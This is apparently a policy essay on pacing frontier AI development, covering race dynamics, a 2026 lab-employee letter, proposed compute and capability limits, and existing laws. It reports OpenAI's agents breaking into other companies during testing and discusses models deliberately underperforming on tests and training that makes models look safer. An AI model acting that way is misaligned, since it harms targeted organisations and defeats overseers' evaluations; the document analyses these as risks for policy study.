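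Even without any concern for future generations, people may be able to justify a much stronger response to AI risk than they are likely to get. One participant in an online debate considered the rule that society should slow AI down only if each year of delay cuts the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point. Given their view of the risk, they thought this rule would justify massive safety spending and probably a delay of about ten years before AI became wildly superhuman. But they saw only about a 7 percent chance that society would come close to such a response.

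If that is right, people who disagree about the value of future generations can still campaign for the same policies for a long time, because political resistance will stop them well before they reach a policy they disagree on. This depends on the commenter's estimates of the risk and of how much delay would lower it. The commenter also accepts that the rule would not support the very long pause MIRI wants.

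### Why companies race towards a danger they share

It can be rational for employees and executives who fear an AI catastrophe to keep working towards stronger AI, given what each company expects its rivals to do. A simple model with invented numbers helps to explain why.

Two companies can each race or hold back. Winning is worth 100 to a company. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 50. If only one races, it wins. A catastrophe hurts both companies equally, whichever of them causes it. Its probability is 5 percent if both hold back, 20 percent if one races and 25 percent if both do. The table shows one company's expected payoff, depending on how much a catastrophe would harm it.

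| Cost of a catastrophe | The company's choice | If its rival holds back | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Hold back | 40 | −40 |
| 200 | Race | **60** | **0** |
| 500 | Hold back | **25** | −100 |
| 500 | Race | 0 | **−75** |

When the loss from a catastrophe is 200, each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both race and get 0, although each would get 40 if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Jones and Axios describe. A promise to hold back won't help, because each company would gain by breaking it, so somebody has to impose a penalty or reduce the prize.

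When the loss from a catastrophe is 500, a company does best by doing whatever its rival does. Neither needs the threat of a penalty to hold back, as long as it can be sure the other is doing the same. If they can't check, they may still end up racing, which leaves both far worse off.

Fear of a catastrophe does little to deter a company once its rival is racing, because the danger is already 20 percent and joining the race adds only five percentage points. With these numbers, a company would hold back on its own only if the loss from a catastrophe were more than 1,000, ten times the value of winning. If joining added no danger, the company would race however bad the catastrophe was.

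Verification alone may therefore restrain companies that are very worried, but not one that thinks the danger is small. One such company could make the others race again, which is a reason to back an agreement with law. The model also leaves out governments and investors, who may want a company to continue when its managers would prefer to stop.

### What the laboratories have asked for

The July 2026 request from AI employees fits the case in which worried rivals need reassurance. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists senior signatories including Dario Amodei, Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

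In an open letter, frontier lab employees wrote that competitive pressure stops any company or country from slowing down alone. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Mowshowitz reproduces the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

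The letter does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signatories he had spoken to wanted to be able to pause later, with a third party to support it, but did not want a pause now. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had helped shape the letter's wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

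The breadth of support is good evidence that modest requests are easier to agree on, but weaker evidence that the signatories would later accept a pause, because signing required very little of their companies. Anthropic had gone somewhat further in June, when it became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause.

Altman said that the break-in forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, so a short pause by one company is possible without an agreement after a bad enough shock. But several outside experts told Fortune that the episode might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI had pledged to pause development at that level until it could build better controls. When Fortune published Nolan's report, the company had not confirmed whether it had reached the threshold. A voluntary commitment is much less useful if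 the company that made it also decides when it applies.

### Four ways to pace American development

The week after the letter appeared, the AI Futures Project suggested four measures that the United States could impose without waiting for other countries.

1. **A temporary pause.** Companies would have to use all their computing power to serve customers, which would leave none for training. They could still stockpile data for later training, and researchers could find more efficient ways to run models.
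2. **Fixed shares of computing power.** This is the plan that reserves 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research. Companies would have to publish the results of the safety research and most of its code, so a company that used the safety share to build stronger AI would give its discoveries to its rivals. But companies might keep their newest methods out of the safety work to avoid publishing them, which would make that work less useful.
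3. **An age limit on AI researchers.** Companies could use AI in AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors would have to decide which activities count as AI research.
4. **A cap on risk.** This is the monthly limit on each company's existential risk, with independent assessors as judges. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a hostile government could use the system to punish a company it disliked.

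The forecasters consider a well-run cap on risk the best of these measures. But because a cap needs more preparation, they would start with the pause, or with one of the two intermediate measures if dangerous abilities still seem far enough away. So although moderate measures may attract more votes than a pause, they can be much harder to run. It is easier for an auditor to check whether a company has stopped training than to check whether its monthly existential risk is 0.9 or 1.1 percent.

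The age limit has a political advantage that the other measures lack. It would slow AI down a lot if AI were rapidly improving itself, but very little if AI were improving slowly, because a nine-month-old model would then be nearly as good as a new one. People who doubt that rapid self-improvement will happen can therefore accept the rule as insurance for people who fear it, which is the kind of bargain that Wiblin's argument favours. The rule would also let the public use new models before companies used them to build the next generation.

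All four measures depend on how long the United States can delay without losing its lead over China. The AI Futures Project estimates that lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. Chinese companies learn a lot from the outputs of American models and from American algorithms, so slowing American development would slow them too. On that estimate or MIRI's shorter one, the United States could pause briefly but could not carry out a halt of several decades alone.

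An international agreement could provide years or decades of extra time, but at least two governments would have to accept the same auditors and rules. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting with domestic restrictions and extending them abroad later. China might copy the restrictions because it wants safe development too, and even if it didn't, the experience would help in setting up a later agreement. Shulman's fear that unilateral restraint wastes a country's lead still applies, but the AI Futures Project replies that American companies cannot yet protect their models from theft by other governments, so a country that races ahead may lose its lead anyway.

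### A limit on how capable AI may become

On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, a more ambitious measure than tools for a future slowdown. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that laboratories would agree on the limits and would need safeguards in place before each step up. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. OpenAI has also called for shared standards on "when development should slow or stop".

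A limit requires something to measure, and Pachocki suggests perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 2.1 in this example. A lower loss means better prediction and usually a more capable model.

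Under Pachocki's plan, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to pass a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring its AI. He published OpenAI's figures as a first step, although they give competitors a clearer idea of the company's progress.

As algorithms improve, the limits on computing power in MIRI's draft agreement would gradually become less restrictive. A limit on loss would account for any improvement, whatever its source. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a similar comment from someone at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, who was unsure that perplexity was the right measure but thought it much better than computing power alone.

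Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to the OpenAI proposal four days later by publishing Anthropic's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan welcomes shared measures and calls loss an excellent research tool, but doubts that it would work as a basis for limits. Developers measure loss before reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code, solve scientific problems and follow their developers' rules. Kaplan argues that loss therefore leaves out much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game a limit based on it, and that such a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

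A limit on loss alone has a serious gap, because a company could stop just short of the limit and then use all its spare computing power to make the model better at AI research. MIRI's draft agreement deals with a similar gap by separately limiting further training of existing models, and OpenAI's plan would need something comparable. Regulators could also test finished models directly. The AI Futures Project suggests a combined index of benchmark results, with some tests kept private so that companies can't train for them. Companies might still train models to deliberately do badly on the tests, but the project's forecasters think auditors could probably detect this, for example by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks and seeing whether its scores jump.

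The exchange shows that two rival companies are willing to reveal sensitive figures and discuss how to measure a limit, but it does not create a limit. Unless outsiders had the authority to decide, a company could still dispute whether it had met a safety milestone, as happened with OpenAI's threshold in July.

### What has become binding

New York, Illinois and California have passed laws on frontier AI safety. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Congress has passed no comparable law, and Democrats there are divided between calls to freeze data centre construction and fear of losing the race to China.

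The US government has imposed stronger restrictions without a new law. Nolan reports that the Trump administration spent about two months in mid-2026 restricting frontier models, with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers.

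| Measure | What it covers | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Laws in New York, Illinois and California | Frontier AI safety, including disclosure and incident reports in California | Yes |
| The EU's AI Act | Assessing and reducing serious risks | Yes |
| American restrictions on models in mid-2026 | Access to particular models | Yes, while they lasted |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Tools for a possible slowdown | No |
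| The AI Futures Project's four measures | The pace of development | No |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | How capable AI may become | No |

The record supports the claim that disclosure rules are easier to get than a pause, but it doesn't show that every moderate measure is easy to get. Neither the California law nor the European one requires companies to devote a fixed share of their computing power to safety, so heavy safety spending still depends mostly on what companies and donors choose to do.

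The restrictions of mid-2026 also show that an alarmed government can act quickly and drastically. But they only limited who could use a model and did not stop companies from building stronger ones. One of the two OpenAI models involved in the break-in was an internal prototype that the company never meant to release, so limits on release would not have stopped it.

The sponsors of the existing laws provide the strongest evidence that those laws are too weak. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) describes coordinated pacing as "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe". The legislators call on the laboratories to immediately negotiate a pacing framework with independent verification. They still want governments to act, but they expect AI to advance faster than governments can respond.

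Their appeal relies on companies to act first, but those companies say they can't slow down alone. Verification would help the worried companies trust one another, but it wouldn't stop a company from refusing to join unless a government could compel it to.

### Building the capacity to regulate first

As a middle course, governments could build the capacity to regulate now and impose heavy restrictions later if they need them. The legal scholars Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock call this "radical optionality". It resembles Carlsmith's proposal to build the brakes, and much of what the July signatories asked for would fit within it.

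The AI Futures Project's list of preparations illustrates what this would involve. Governments could choose auditors and negotiate their access to companies in advance, so that inspections could begin at short notice. Companies could share more about their safety incidents, their use of computing power and any training that made their models look safer than they were. Engineers could develop devices that monitor data centres and confirm that the chips are running models for customers instead of training new ones.

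These preparations would mainly make a pause within the United States less disruptive and more effective, since the forecasters think the government could already impose a crude one with little setup time. Preparation matters more for an international pause, because countries might have to shut down most of their AI chips if they had no reliable way to check each other's data centres. Reliable checks would allow companies to keep serving customers.

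The main weakness of this approach is that the warning may come too late. Suppose again that the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, that a clear warning comes in time in 60 percent of the cases that would otherwise end in catastrophe, and that a prepared government acts on half of those warnings and prevents the catastrophe. Preparation then removes three percentage points of risk. If there is a 50 percent chance that governments adopt it, it is worth 1.5 points, five times as much as campaigning for the one-year pause, which is unlikely to succeed. If a warning comes in time in only 10 percent of cases, preparation is worth 0.25 points, slightly less than campaigning for the pause.

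The 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models is partly encouraging, because it gave people a clear warning and killed no one. But Hugging Face, one of the companies attacked, detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. A government that relies on developers to warn it may therefore lose time it needs.

Waiting for a particular milestone is risky too. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin roughly when AI fully automates software engineering. But it warns that a government planning to wait until then might change its mind, or that companies might pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agreed that AI had reached this one.

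Governments could reduce this problem by writing the trigger for a pause into law in advance. For example, training runs above a certain size could stop automatically if outside testers found that a model could do most AI research without human help, and resume only after a vote. Political delay would then keep training paused rather than let it continue. But a false alarm would also stop development, so the law would need a quick way to review the evidence.

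The AI Futures Project's members disagree about whether aggressive pacing should begin today, but they all support an immediate trial of moderate pacing. They think the trial that would do the most direct good is requiring companies to devote 5 to 20 percent of their computing power to published safety research. Companies will have lost little if the danger proves small, and if a warning comes late, auditors will at least be familiar with the companies they have to restrain.
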